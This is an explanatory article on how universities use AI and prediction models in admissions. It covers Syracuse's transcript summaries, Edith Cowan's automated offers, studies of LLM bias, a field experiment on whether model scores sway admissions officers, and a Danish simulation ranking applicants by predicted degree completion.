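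The Duke Chronicle (2024) reported that Duke University's admissions staff had stopped giving essays numerical ratings because of generative AI and admissions consultants, though they still consider the essays. Virginia Tech's readers score fit with the university's mission as well as style, so its scores may stay useful for longer. But chatbots can also help applicants with content, and a model trained on past admissions cycles may score new answers by patterns that applicants have since learned to produce.

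### Why errors in Syracuse's summaries are hard to see

In November 2026, Syracuse University announced that AI would "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts. According to Higher Ed Dive, the system converts grades to a uniform scale, gathers information about the applicant's high school and drafts a short summary that it attaches to the application. Admissions readers can also ask it questions about the file. Denny Nicholson, the dean of admissions, said that a member of the admissions team makes every decision and that only people carry out the later stages.

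Errors in Syracuse's AI summaries are harder to detect than errors in Virginia Tech's AI scores, although Syracuse's AI may seem less influential because it does not rate applicants. At Virginia Tech, when a human reader gives an answer a 9 and the model gives it a 5, the difference shows that at least one score is doubtful. Syracuse has no second summary to compare, so an officer would have to check the summary against the original file, which it was meant to save them from reading.

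Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. Suppose a student's grades fell in tenth grade, and one sentence in a teacher's letter explains that she was caring for a sick parent. If an AI summary reports the fall but leaves out the reason, every statement in it is true, and the admissions reader sees no sign that anything is missing. Richard Beatty, who oversees enrolment at Stony Brook University, told Gecker that he wants AI summaries to bring out this kind of circumstance. A hurried reader may then learn something they would have missed, but a reader who expects the tool to mention such circumstances may be too confident when it leaves one out.

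Being able to ask the AI questions helps only if the reader suspects a problem. A reader might ask whether the applicant took calculus, and the AI might answer no because the school calls the course "Analysis", leaving the reader little reason to ask again. Asking again would not be an independent check either, because the AI may misread the transcript the same way both times.

Syracuse tested its process on past applications with personal information removed. Higher Ed Dive did not report an error rate from these tests, and the university did not immediately answer the publication's questions, including one about which software the university uses. A more informative test would give one group of officers the original files and another group the same files with summaries, then compare their ratings. This could reveal important omissions without anyone having to guess where they are. The university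 would need to keep some information about applicants' backgrounds to see whether the summaries served some groups worse than others.

Georgia Tech uses AI for a narrower task, and the people affected can find mistakes more easily. Its tool reads transfer students' transcripts so that staff no longer have to enter every course by hand, which helps the university tell students sooner how many credits will transfer. A student who gets no credit for an organic chemistry course they took can see the error and complain, whereas an applicant to Syracuse probably never sees their summary and so can't notice if it omits something.

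Caltech's AI video interviews add new evidence to an applicant's file rather than summarizing what is already there. According to the Los Angeles Times, roughly 10% of recent early applicants had one. The people who review the recordings can notice a badly chosen question and make allowances for it. Ashley Pallie, the dean of undergraduate admissions, told CNN that ideally every applicant would be interviewed by a human.

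### Who decides which cases are uncertain at Edith Cowan

Edith Cowan University receives about 70,000 admission applications a year. According to iTnews, its system combines the published entry requirements for a course with the application form, uploaded documents and the university's existing records. It then recommends an outcome and explains how the evidence relates to the requirements. Uncertain or complex cases go to an experienced assessor.

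Edith Cowan is mainly checking whether an applicant meets the requirements for a course, which is a different task from Virginia Tech's. Applicants can often check this themselves against the published rules. However, its staff told a conference held by Databricks, which supplies the technology, that admission can't simply follow a checklist because applicants come by many different routes.

The university has not said publicly who defines "uncertain", or how. The definition may be a written rule, for example that a person assesses every application with a foreign qualification or a missing document. Staff could inspect and dispute such a rule. Alternatively, the software may calculate a confidence score for each application and refer those that score below a level someone has set. Those are not necessarily the applications it gets wrong. If it mistook a foreign diploma for a lower qualification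 with 98% confidence, it would not refer the application to an assessor as uncertain.

Whoever chooses the setting also decides how much work people do and, in practice, which applicants get human judgement. Suppose the system refers 20% of the 70,000 applications, or 14,000, and is wrong about 1% of the other 56,000. It would make 560 errors that it did not mark as uncertain. If the university halved the referrals to save time, assessors would see 7,000 fewer cases and miss some mistakes they used to catch, adding to the 560.

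For now, people can review the recommendations before an outcome is final. Peter Corbett, the director of student administration, said the university was "reasonably confident we don't need a human-in-the-loop every time" and would like the system to make offers automatically. The university has not set a date for this change. The legal status of such offers depends on the country and on how the system works.

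Automatic offers would be less dangerous for applicants than automatic rejections. If software could only make an offer or refer the case to a person, no one would lose a place without human review. The university could also look for wrong offers by checking which students struggled. But those students would bear much of the harm of enrolling in an unsuitable course, and the university has an incentive to be generous with offers because admissions are closely linked to its revenue. Staff also described fast replies as a competitive advantage. Applicants whom the system refers, particularly those with unusual qualifications, might wait longer than everyone else.

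### Tests of language models as application readers

The largest recent experiment gave models much more authority than Virginia Tech or Syracuse does. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 fictional applicants with grades, test scores, activities and signs of family income. They based the links between these features on real American data, so richer applicants tended to have higher test scores. Four small, freely available models from 2024 acted as an admissions committee member at 60 real colleges and replied only "admit" or "reject". The experiment used two versions of the instructions and 4.8 million prompts in total.

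At colleges that actually accept fewer than 15% of applicants, Mistral admitted over 40%, while Llama rejected almost everyone at every type of college. Small changes to the prompt also affected decisions. At moderately selective colleges, Gemma admitted 74.2% of applicants when the prompt gave only a broad range for the college's acceptance rate, and 33.3% when it gave the exact rate. Llama admitted plausible numbers once the researchers asked for a short explanation with each decision. In a real office, the person who writes the prompt could change more outcomes than any individual admissions officer.

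Academic performance was the strongest factor in an applicant's favour, but the models also favoured poorer applicants over richer ones with similar records. When the prompt omitted the exact acceptance rate, eligibility for an application fee waiver, which signals low income, multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87, depending on the model. That would raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. A college that wants to favour poorer applicants would presumably want to choose the size of the preference itself. Nghiem and colleagues say that asking the models for explanations amplified the preference, but in their own statistical model the effect of fee waivers generally became weaker.

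These results are weak evidence about bias in today's models, which are far more capable, and they concern only profiles without essays. The variation between models is more relevant, because a university that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change its admissions policy. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on student selection in which even the direction of bias differed between versions of a model, and recommends auditing each version separately.

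Research on essay scoring gives more direct evidence about writing. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025), a language model could partly infer from an essay whether the writer was a native speaker of English. Its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. Removing names from applications, as Chapel Hill did before it sent essays to its contractor, would not prevent this, because the model makes the inference from the writing itself. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared language models with an older type of scoring software. Both gave students who were learning English different scores than human raters did, and the older software had the larger gaps overall. The human scores may be biased too, so a gap does not show whether the human or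 the machine score is wrong.

Purdue University used a model to score real applicants. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes a summer research program for undergraduates that received about 3,000 applications. Fixed criteria, such as a minimum grade average, cut these to about 1,200. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored each remaining applicant's statement of purpose on six qualities, including initiative and problem solving, for a maximum of 18 points. The model had to give reasons for and against each score and quote the statement in support. The whole batch took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

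A single coordinator then went through the results in order of score and chose the strong candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that human judgement remained central and that the model did not shortlist anyone. But the coordinator finished in about four hours, an average of 12 seconds per applicant for statements of 500 to 2,000 words. The model took about 14 seconds. In that time the coordinator could check a few quotations but could not read most of the statements, and the developers say the quotations were there to make a full rereading unnecessary. Checking quotations can reveal evidence that the model invented, but not a better passage that it overlooked.

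The scores were least certain for weaker applicants. When the developers ran three OpenAI models on the same statements, the highest and lowest totals differed on average by about two points or less for applicants to whom GPT-5.2 gave 13 or more, and by at least four points for those to whom it gave less than 10. The low-scoring applicants were also at the bottom of the coordinator's list, where a capable person with a bad score was least likely to get a second look. The developers compared the model's scores with human ones only informally and plan a proper study. They had adjusted the prompt until the model matched the coordinator's scores on a handful of sample statements, so agreement on those samples is not evidence of how well it would do on the rest.

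### Speed, consistency and the alternatives

The universities' argument from speed is strong but limited. Earlier decisions give applicants more time to compare offers, and overworked readers make mistakes. The argument from consistency is weaker, because consistent scores can still be wrong. At Chapel Hill, Feldman said that the software's scores were generally more consistent than human graders' scores. But scores stay consistent only while the software stays the same. Aggarwal and colleagues had to revisit their sample statements whenever they changed models.

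Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor who studies the ethics of AI, told Bloomberg that using AI to grade essays rewards predictability, according to Dnes.bg. An original answer may resemble few past answers that scored highly. Virginia Tech's rule offers some protection. If a person gives such an answer an 11 and the model gives it a 7, another person will read it. Purdue's process had no separate human score to compare with the model's, so it relied on the coordinator to notice an original statement.

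Other critics object that many colleges apply a double standard by using AI to read application essays while restricting how applicants may use it to write them. *The admissions process is compromised by AI and the Board of Trustees* (2025), an editorial in Chapel Hill's student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, treated the hidden use of AI as a matter of trust in the university. Virginia Tech announced its system before using it, which answers the complaint about secrecy, but applicants still can't judge the system's accuracy.

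A university can handle a high volume of applications without AI. The University of California, Los Angeles, has more than 145,000 first-year applicants, about two and a half times as many as Virginia Tech. Two people evaluate each applicant, which takes more than 300 readers. The University of Michigan hires 125 to 150 part-time readers for $500,000 a year, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. That comes to a little over $4 for each of its more than 115,000 applications, not counting permanent staff.

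WSB-TV's *Georgia universities remove essay requirements as applicant numbers rise* reported that Georgia Tech and the University of Georgia have dropped their supplemental essays. Mary Tipton Woolley, Georgia Tech's director of undergraduate admission, cited AI as one reason. She also said that standard advice on what colleges want had made the essays sound alike, which suggests that they were losing value even for human readers. Both universities still require the personal essay in the Common App, the shared application form.

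## A field experiment on whether a score sways admissions officers

Neither Virginia Tech nor Syracuse has published evidence of how much its AI's output changes what admissions staff decide. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured this with real applicants, run with the admissions office of a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. Officers read 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two prediction models chosen at random. Applicants got in slightly more often when officers saw the higher of the two scores, but chance could easily explain the difference.

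### What the scores were for

The university used to rely heavily on standardised test scores to decide which applications to read first. When it made the tests optional during the pandemic, that method stopped working well, while the number of applications kept rising. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) tried a model trained on past admission decisions as a substitute, using 13,248 applications to a selective American institution. The model did better than an SAT-based rule and matched the demographic make-up of the last admitted class.

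Like GRADE at Texas, the two models in the experiment estimated the probability that the university would admit an applicant. They used most of what applicants enter in the Common App, including grades, courses, essays, activities, intended major, gender and race. They did not use SAT or ACT scores, and the researchers had no access to recommendation letters or school counsellors' reports. The university showed officers each probability as a decile from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the tenth of applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission.

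Officers could use the decile to organise their work, for example by reading high-scoring applications first. The university never used it as a threshold, and officers were free to disagree with it. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, a study of the same admissions office, Lee, Harvey and colleagues report that a seasonal reader reviews each application first, followed by a member of the office's staff.

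### How the experiment worked

Both models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no rules. Model 1 learned from applicants in the 2020–21 cycle, and Model 2 learned from applicants in both 2019–20 and 2020–21. They performed similarly overall. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from 2020–21, chosen at random from outside the training data, Model 1 would score the admitted one higher 86.9% of the time, and Model 2 87.8% of the time.

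The models nevertheless disagreed on the decile of 73.2% of applicants, a high degree of predictive multiplicity. For 41% of applicants the scores were at least two deciles apart, and for 21% at least three. Disagreement was more common in the middle of the range than at the ends. The models learned from different admissions cycles, so some of the disagreement probably reflects real changes in admissions between the two years.

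The disagreement made an ethical experiment possible. Every score was the genuine output of a model that the university could reasonably have used. Randomly raising some applicants' scores and lowering others' would have measured a score's influence more directly, but a university could not justify giving officers false information about real applicants. Model 2 did slightly better in every test, which weakens the claim that the models were equally good, but its older data might have suited the new cycle less well. A research ethics board approved the study, and the admissions office wanted to know how much the scores affected its staff.

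Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the design had real consequences for applicants whose officers saw the lower score. But a university that simply buys one model also leaves to chance whether an applicant gets the higher or lower score, and it doesn't learn whether the score sways its officers.

The quantity they measured is called algorithmic sensitivity. Let Yᵢ(a) be 1 if the university would admit applicant i when officers see score a, and 0 if it would not. For a higher score aᴴ and a lower score aᴸ, algorithmic sensitivity is the average difference in outcomes:

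AS(aᴴ, aᴸ) = E[Yᵢ(aᴴ) − Yᵢ(aᴸ)]

A value of 0.10 means that showing the higher score raises the chance of admission by ten percentage points. A negative value means that showing the higher score lowers that chance. The measure does not assume that there is a correct decision, which suits holistic admissions, but it therefore cannot show whether a score made decisions better or worse.

No one can observe the same application under both scores, so the researchers compared groups. The random draw chose which model's score to show, and either model's score could be the higher one. The researchers therefore split the applicants by which model had scored them higher, calculated the effect of showing the higher score in each group, and took a weighted average. The 5,240 applicants with identical scores could not contribute to the estimate, but they provided a check on the method. Their admission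 rates should not depend on the draw, and the researchers found no significant difference.

### The result

| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admission rate when officers saw the lower score | Admission rate when officers saw the higher score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% | +0.29 |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% | +0.56 |
| Both groups together | 14,305 | 3.96% | 4.38% | +0.42 |

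The overall difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.21. If the scores had no influence, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

The researchers also found no significant effect within any group by sex, race, nationality or parents' education, but these estimates are less precise because the groups are smaller. For the 1,740 applicants from under-represented minorities whose scores differed, the estimate was a rise of 1.56 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 4.

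### How much influence the data leave room for

The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores had no effect larger than roughly one point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

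The best estimate is a relative increase of about 11%. Officers saw the lower score for roughly 7,150 of the applicants on whom the models disagreed. If the estimate is right, about 30 more of these applicants would have been admitted had officers seen the higher score. At the top of the interval, it would be about 75 more. Because places are limited, most of them would have taken places from other applicants.

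The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.9 points, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.4 points. The researchers would have needed about five times as many applicants to detect the smaller effect reliably. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the score does not have a strong influence on admissions officers, but only weak evidence against a modest influence.

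Many of the disagreements also could not have mattered much, because an applicant with a 3 from one model and a 5 from the other was unlikely to get in either way. The researchers therefore looked separately at applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10, and they report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points. That figure appears to have the wrong sign, because the admission rates they print for these applicants rise from 9.2% to 9.7%, an increase of about 0.5 points, with an interval from roughly −1.4 to 2.4. Here too, the data are compatible with a relative increase of a quarter.

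There is a similar slip in the test of whether influence grows as the models disagree more. Where Model 1 gave the higher score, the published effects for each size of gap have their signs reversed. At a gap of three deciles, for example, the paper reports a significant fall, but the university admitted 5.31% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 1.57% when they saw the lower one. The overall result of 0.42 points is unaffected. Recalculating from the admission rates and combining both groups gives:

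| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Rate with lower score | Rate with higher score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% | +1.2 |

For gaps of two to six deciles together, showing the higher score raised the admission rate from about 3.1% to 4.2%. The difference of 1.1 points has a standard error of about 0.4, which would make it statistically significant if the comparison had been planned in advance. It was not planned, and it is easy to find a pattern by choosing where to divide the data afterwards. The large fall at a gap of five also doesn't fit an influence that grows with disagreement, although it is based on only 12 admissions. The corrected figures do not prove that the scores swayed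 officers, but they are less consistent with no influence at all than the published signs suggest.

### What a small effect cannot show

If the true effect is close to zero, officers may have ignored the scores, in which case the tool did little for the university. Or they may have taken the scores seriously but understood that a 6 and an 8 mean nearly the same thing. A change from 2 to 9 might then still have swayed them, but the two models rarely disagreed that much. Lee and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations.

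The paper describes the scores as consequential inputs because applicants with higher displayed scores got in more often. But the models predicted admission from much of the same information that officers read, so high-scoring applicants would have done better even if no officer had looked at a score.

The experiment also measured only the final decision. A seasonal reader might have rated an applicant too low because of a poor score, and the second reader might then have corrected the rating. Scores could also have changed how long officers spent on a file or whom they put on the waiting list. These effects might not appear in admission rates.

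The experiment also cannot measure the effect of showing officers a score at all, because they saw one for every applicant. If scores led officers to skim applications in the bottom deciles, that would have happened whichever model produced the scores. Measuring that effect would require a group of applications without scores.

The experiment also cannot detect errors common to both models, just as errors shared by reader and model go undetected at Virginia Tech. If both models gave an applicant a 3 because past officers had undervalued her school, she got the same score whichever model was randomly chosen. The finding that officers did not favour one model's scores therefore does not show whether either model was fair.

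The result also doesn't show that officers caught mistakes in the scores. An officer who never looks at the score won't be misled by a bad one, but won't correct it either, and may make mistakes of their own. To test whether people catch errors, researchers need cases with a known right answer, as in many laboratory studies of human oversight.

### Why summaries may have more influence

The conditions in this experiment favoured independent judgement. The officers were experienced, had broad discretion, and saw a single number beside a full application. The university had told them the number was only a rough guide. A score could influence staff more where they have less discretion or where the score triggers an action, as it can in student advising at Georgia State University.

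A summary written by a language model is harder to set aside than a decile. An officer who distrusts a score of 4 can read the application and form a view without it, but a hurried officer may read only the summary. Language models can also give reasons for a score, and a plausible reason may persuade an officer who would have ignored the number. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 hiring study by Wilson and colleagues, in which biased recommendations from language models did alter people's decisions.

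Universities could adapt the experiment to test this. Two comparable language models would each summarise every application, and officers would see one of the two summaries, chosen at random. Independent readers could judge beforehand which summary was more favourable. If admission rates depended on which summary officers saw, the choice of model would be affecting who got in.

### What happens when the ranking leaves out race

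The models in the experiment used applicants' race. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court effectively ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, so universities could no longer use such models unchanged. Lee, Harvey and colleagues simulated the ruling's effect at this university by training a model on three earlier cycles and applying it to the 15,540 applicants of 2022–23. They looked at the top two deciles, whose applications the admissions office wanted to read first.

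With all the data, 53% of this top group came from under-represented minorities (Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants). When the researchers removed the 12 inputs that described race and ethnicity, the share fell to 20%. Among those in the group who submitted a test score, the average rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. Removing the applicant's intended major instead left the minority share almost unchanged, at 52%.

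The fall is so large because the model was trained to predict the university's past decisions. Under-represented minorities made up 16% of applicants in 2022–23 but 51% of those the university admitted. To predict those decisions well, the model has to reproduce that preference, which it mostly can't do without data on race.

The finding that academic merit did not improve is less certain. Average test results were already so high that they had little room to rise, and about a third of the applicants had not submitted any. The researchers also measured the share of the top group that the university had admitted or waitlisted, which rose from 47% to 49%. But this, like GRADE's accuracy figure, measures only agreement with past decisions.

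The researchers also tested how much a place in the top group depended on chance. They retrained the model 1,000 times on random samples of the same data and counted an applicant's result as consistent if at least 97.5% of the versions agreed:

| | Model with race | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top group | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Depends on the training sample | 31% | 42% |

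The top group always contains 20% of applicants, so even with race included, more than half of its members in any one version were there partly because of which past applicants were used for training. This is a cleaner measure of predictive multiplicity than the disagreement in the field experiment, because all the versions were trained on data from the same years. Removing race made the ranking more arbitrary, probably because race was a strong predictor and the model then had to separate applicants by smaller differences.

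It is less clear how many people would lose a place at the university as a result. Lee, Harvey and colleagues assume that reading order matters because the class may be full before officers reach the last files, but they could not measure how much it matters. The field experiment estimated a small effect from displaying scores, and that estimate already includes the effect of being read earlier if officers used the scores to order their reading. But many of the score differences in the experiment would not have moved an applicant into or out of the top group. The fall from 53% to 20% is best understood as a change in whose applications officers read first.

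According to FutureEd's *Research Notes*, a study of more than 12 million students by researchers affiliated with the College Board found that the ruling made high-achieving minority students less likely to enrol at highly selective colleges. The simulation's result was in the same direction, but the study's finding reflects everything colleges and applicants did in response to the ruling, so it does not show what ranking software contributed.

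### Why capacity limits make admissions hard to predict

A model trained on past decisions also learns from past competition. If a university has room for 1,000 students, an applicant who got in last year might have been rejected if 50 more people with stronger records had applied. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. A standard model gives an applicant with record x a score s(x) and predicts admission if s(x) is at least a fixed threshold t. It scores each applicant separately, but the real decision depends on everyone who applied.

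They describe admission processes by two properties. Instability is the largest number of decisions about existing applicants that can change when one new person applies. Variability is the number of different admitted people whom a newcomer could displace, depending on who the newcomer is. They define variability for processes where a newcomer changes at most one decision about existing applicants.

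A school that admits the 100 applicants with the best grades has an instability of one and a variability of one, because any stronger newcomer displaces the person in 100th place. If it fills half its places by English scores and half by mathematics scores, the variability rises to two, because a newcomer who is good at English and one who is good at mathematics displace different people.

Instability is higher when applicants complement each other. Suppose a music program wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, but too few cellists apply, so it fills its last places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the program might admit her along with a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and turn away two bassists. Her application would then have changed the decisions on three other applicants. In a program that assembles string quartets, one new application can change the decisions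 on seven others.

Dong and colleagues prove that no model with a fixed threshold can fully reproduce a selection process with a limited number of places. A model that ranks all applicants and selects the top group can do so only if the school itself uses a single ranking. A selective university that wants a mix of subjects, backgrounds and talents does not use one, so no list of scores can match its decisions for every possible pool. A model may still predict well when the pool changes little.

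The researchers tested how much this matters in practice using applications to 199 New York City high school programs. They simulated decisions with fixed admission rules, trained models on the 2021 applicants, and then gradually replaced those applicants with ones from 2022. When places were limited, accuracy fell even for the remaining 2021 applicants, whose own records had not changed. Among the rules that real programs use, accuracy barely fell for those with a single ranking and fell more for those that combine several rankings. These rules are explicit and the researchers designed the test to make prediction easy, so holistic decisions are probably harder to predict.

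Deciles solve part of the problem, because they compare applicants with the current pool. If every applicant is stronger than last year, the top decile still contains only a tenth of them. But deciles do not adjust for the mix of applicants. If fewer good physicists apply than usual, the university may have good reason to admit one the model ranks in the sixth decile. An officer who admits that physicist is not necessarily correcting a model error, since the same applicant might well have been rejected a year earlier.

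## A Danish simulation of ranking applicants by machine

GRADE and the models in the American field experiment were trained to predict admission decisions. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to predict whether students would complete their degrees. They used Danish national records to examine whether such models would rank applicants better than school grades or human assessors do. The study was a simulation and affected no real applicants.

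### How Denmark fills its places

Danish applicants can list up to eight specific degree programs, such as economics at the University of Copenhagen, in order of preference. A central system offers each applicant a place on the first program on their list where they rank high enough. In 2026 it offered places to 58,673 of 84,036 applicants and turned away 10,275 others who met the entry requirements, according to Uddannelses- og Forskningsstyrelsen's *Optagelsen 2026* (2026), the higher education agency's official figures.

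Each program can rank applicants in two ways. Quota 1 includes everyone and uses only their average grade from upper secondary school. Applicants can also choose to be considered in quota 2, where faculty members usually rank them on criteria the program announces in advance, such as work experience, an admission test or a written application. About 30% of students enter through quota 2, according to The Local's *What do Denmark’s 2024 university applications tell us about international study spots?* (2024). A poor result in quota 2 doesn't hurt an applicant's chances in quota 1.

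Quota 1 admission is already automated, based on applicants' grade averages. Unlike in the American experiment, no officer can override the score, so if a model replaced the average, its score alone would determine who is admitted. A great advantage of the average is that applicants can compare theirs with last year's cut-off to judge their chances.

### What the models predicted, and how well

Nielsen and colleagues give two reasons for choosing degree completion as the target. Universities themselves want students to graduate, and receive part of their funding for those who do. Danish students also have less reason to drop out voluntarily than students elsewhere, because they pay no tuition and generally receive state support.

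The researchers trained the models on students admitted from 2006 to 2016 and tested them on those admitted in 2017, much as a ministry would have to apply models trained on past students to new applicants. The main versions used the applicant's degree program and detailed grades from lower and upper secondary school, but no information on sex, origin or family. The simplest model was logistic regression, the weighted-sum method behind GRADE. The most complex was a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It had about 26 million adjustable numbers and treated a student's grades as a sequence of events, like words in a sentence.

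The researchers compared the rankings by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen student who completed a degree than to a randomly chosen student who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Model and inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Grade average and degree program only | 64.6% |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence network), detailed grades | 67.4% |
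| Logistic regression, detailed grades | 68.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, detailed grades | 68.5% |
| Transformer, detailed grades | 69.6% |

Logistic regression achieved almost four-fifths of the transformer's improvement over the grade average, probably because most of the useful information is in the separate grades, which are lost in an average but which a simple model can use. Adding family background, application choices and human rankings never raised the AUC above 70.5%. School records don't show who will fall ill, run out of money or lose interest, and a more complex model can't supply that information.

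The 2024 abstract of *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* emphasized advanced sequential models, while the 2025 version instead emphasizes that most of the gain comes from using any machine learning model at all.

With an AUC of 68.5%, the model still puts nearly one pair of students in three in the wrong order. The figure also slightly overstates how useful the model is for admissions, because it compares students across programs. Completion rates differ between programs, and knowing this raises the AUC but doesn't help anyone choose between two applicants to the same program.

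### A simulated cut of 10%

The second test avoided this problem by ranking students within each program. It imitated a political agreement to reduce bachelor's admissions. Aarhus University's *New agreement to reduce admissions to all Danish universities* reports that the agreement will reduce them by an average of 10.2% in 2025–2029, compared with 2018–2022.

Nielsen and colleagues took the students admitted in 2017 and removed the lowest-ranked tenth of each program, first by the existing ranking and then by each model's. They then checked how many of the removed students had completed their degrees. A low completion rate among them is good, because the ranking removed people who were going to drop out anyway. The outcomes of everyone removed were known, so the test avoids the selective labels problem.

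| Admitted through | Students removed | Completion rate: existing ranking | Completion rate: logistic regression | Completion rate: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota 1 (grades) | 3,470 | 55.4% | 45.6% | 42.2% |
| Quota 2 (human assessment) | 555 | 64.5% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| Both | 4,025 | 56.7% | 47.3% | 43.9% |

Every model beat the existing rankings, by at least 9.8 percentage points in quota 1 and 6.5 points in quota 2. The quota 2 result is less certain because 6.5 points amounts to only 36 students.

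Logistic regression would have kept 377 more future graduates than the existing rankings, or about one for every hundred students who remained. The transformer would have kept another 136. By this measure, logistic regression achieves 73% of the transformer's gain, but the gap between the two models is larger than their 1.1-point difference in AUC suggests.

The errors are large under any method. Of the 4,025 students whom logistic regression would have removed, 1,904 completed their degrees. A ministry that has to cut places might reasonably prefer this to losing 2,281 graduates under the existing rankings, but it could not honestly tell rejected applicants that they would fail, because their chance of graduating was close to even.

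The test also gives the models an advantage. Everyone admitted to medicine through quota 1 has a very high average, so their averages differ too little to help much in predicting who will finish. The models' scores still varied more because the programs had not used them to select students. The test is fair for deciding whom to cut from those already admitted, but it does not show that a model would beat grades by as much among all applicants. Nielsen and colleagues say they cannot tell how well their results extend to people who were not admitted.

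### Why the comparison with human assessors is uneven

Nielsen and Bjerre-Nielsen recommended re-examining quota 2 in a 2023 CPH Tech Policy Brief because human assessment did worse in both prediction and fairness. The brief was based on an earlier version of the study, which covered 444,884 students. The evidence for replacing quota 2 is weaker than the brief suggests.

The assessors applied their program's criteria, which might reward relevant work or a good admission test, rather than trying to predict completion. The models were trained to predict completion, which was also the outcome the researchers used to compare the two. However, the assessors could read essays and CVs that the models were not given, and they still did not rank students better.

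Students admitted through quota 2 are older and have lower grades than other students, yet they complete their degrees more often. Nielsen and colleagues cite research suggesting that the higher completion rate comes mainly from who applies rather than from thorough screening by the assessors. Writing an application takes effort, which may put off people who are not very interested in the program. If so, quota 2 could work well even if the assessors' rankings were poor. If a model ranked everyone automatically, applicants would no longer have to make that effort, and they might be less motivated as a group than the applicants on whom the researchers tested the model.

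### What the fairness results cover

To compare fairness, the researchers measured how accurately each method ranked students in different groups. The groups were men and women; immigrants and their children, and other students; and students above and below the median in family income, wealth and education. The gaps in accuracy between groups were similar for the models and the existing rankings, except that the LSTM had smaller gaps, although its AUC was the lowest of the four models.

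A ranking could be equally accurate at separating future graduates from future dropouts among rich and poor students and still place most of the poor students near the bottom. In further tests of the models, a given score meant about the same chance of completion in every group, but error rates differed. The differences generally worked against disadvantaged groups and, in the comparison by sex, against men. When groups complete at different rates, an imperfect model usually can't have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing in every group.

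The researchers could not run these further tests on the existing rankings, which give each applicant a position but not a probability. So it is unclear whether disadvantaged students would fare better or worse under the models than under grades. A more direct test would be to count how many of them fall into the bottom tenth under each method.

### The estimated return, and the price put on oversight

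Nielsen and colleagues estimate that each additional graduate brings the state about $230,000 in tax. For the 377 graduates that logistic regression would have kept, that comes to $86 million for each year's intake. They were cautious in some respects, using their weakest model and the lowest available estimate of what a Danish degree adds to income.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. It assumes that graduates who lose their place would get no higher education, but 494 of 957 Danish programs still had vacancies after the main round in 2026. If half of these graduates completed another degree, the gain would fall to about $43 million. The calculation also appears to apply a 23% consumption tax to the entire increase in income, although people can only spend what is left after income tax. Correcting this would reduce the estimate by a tenth or more.

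The paper's estimated set-up cost of $1 million looks low. In 2024 the Danish ministry of higher education requested 191.5 million kroner, about $27 million, to modernise its admissions software over ten years (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, 2024). That project is much broader than adding a model, and even a one-off cost of $27 million would not cancel a gain that recurs every year.

Human oversight accounts for $15.6 million of the $16.6 million in estimated annual running costs. The researchers assumed that officials would override the model in 18% of cases, a rate taken from research on judges' bail decisions, and that each override would do no better than the existing rankings. They call this estimate very uncertain. It also rests on the assumption that officials cannot improve on the model's ranking, which the simulation did not test. If officials corrected mistakes more often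 than they introduced them, oversight would add to the return.

### Why a simple model is easier to oversee

A ministry could publish the weights of a logistic regression, and applicants could then check their own scores. The transformer has no equivalent list, and methods that try to explain its predictions can contradict each other and may not reflect how it reached them. EU law classes admissions tools as high-risk. Nielsen and colleagues believe logistic regression could be made to comply, but are unsure whether a transformer could. It is a political question whether another 136 graduates a year would justify a ranking that nobody can fully explain.

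A formula can be readable and still be unacceptable, however. The simple model uses how much an applicant's grades vary, so two people with the same average could get different scores. It also uses grades from before upper secondary school, which quota 1 ignores, so an applicant who struggled early and then did well could lose a place.

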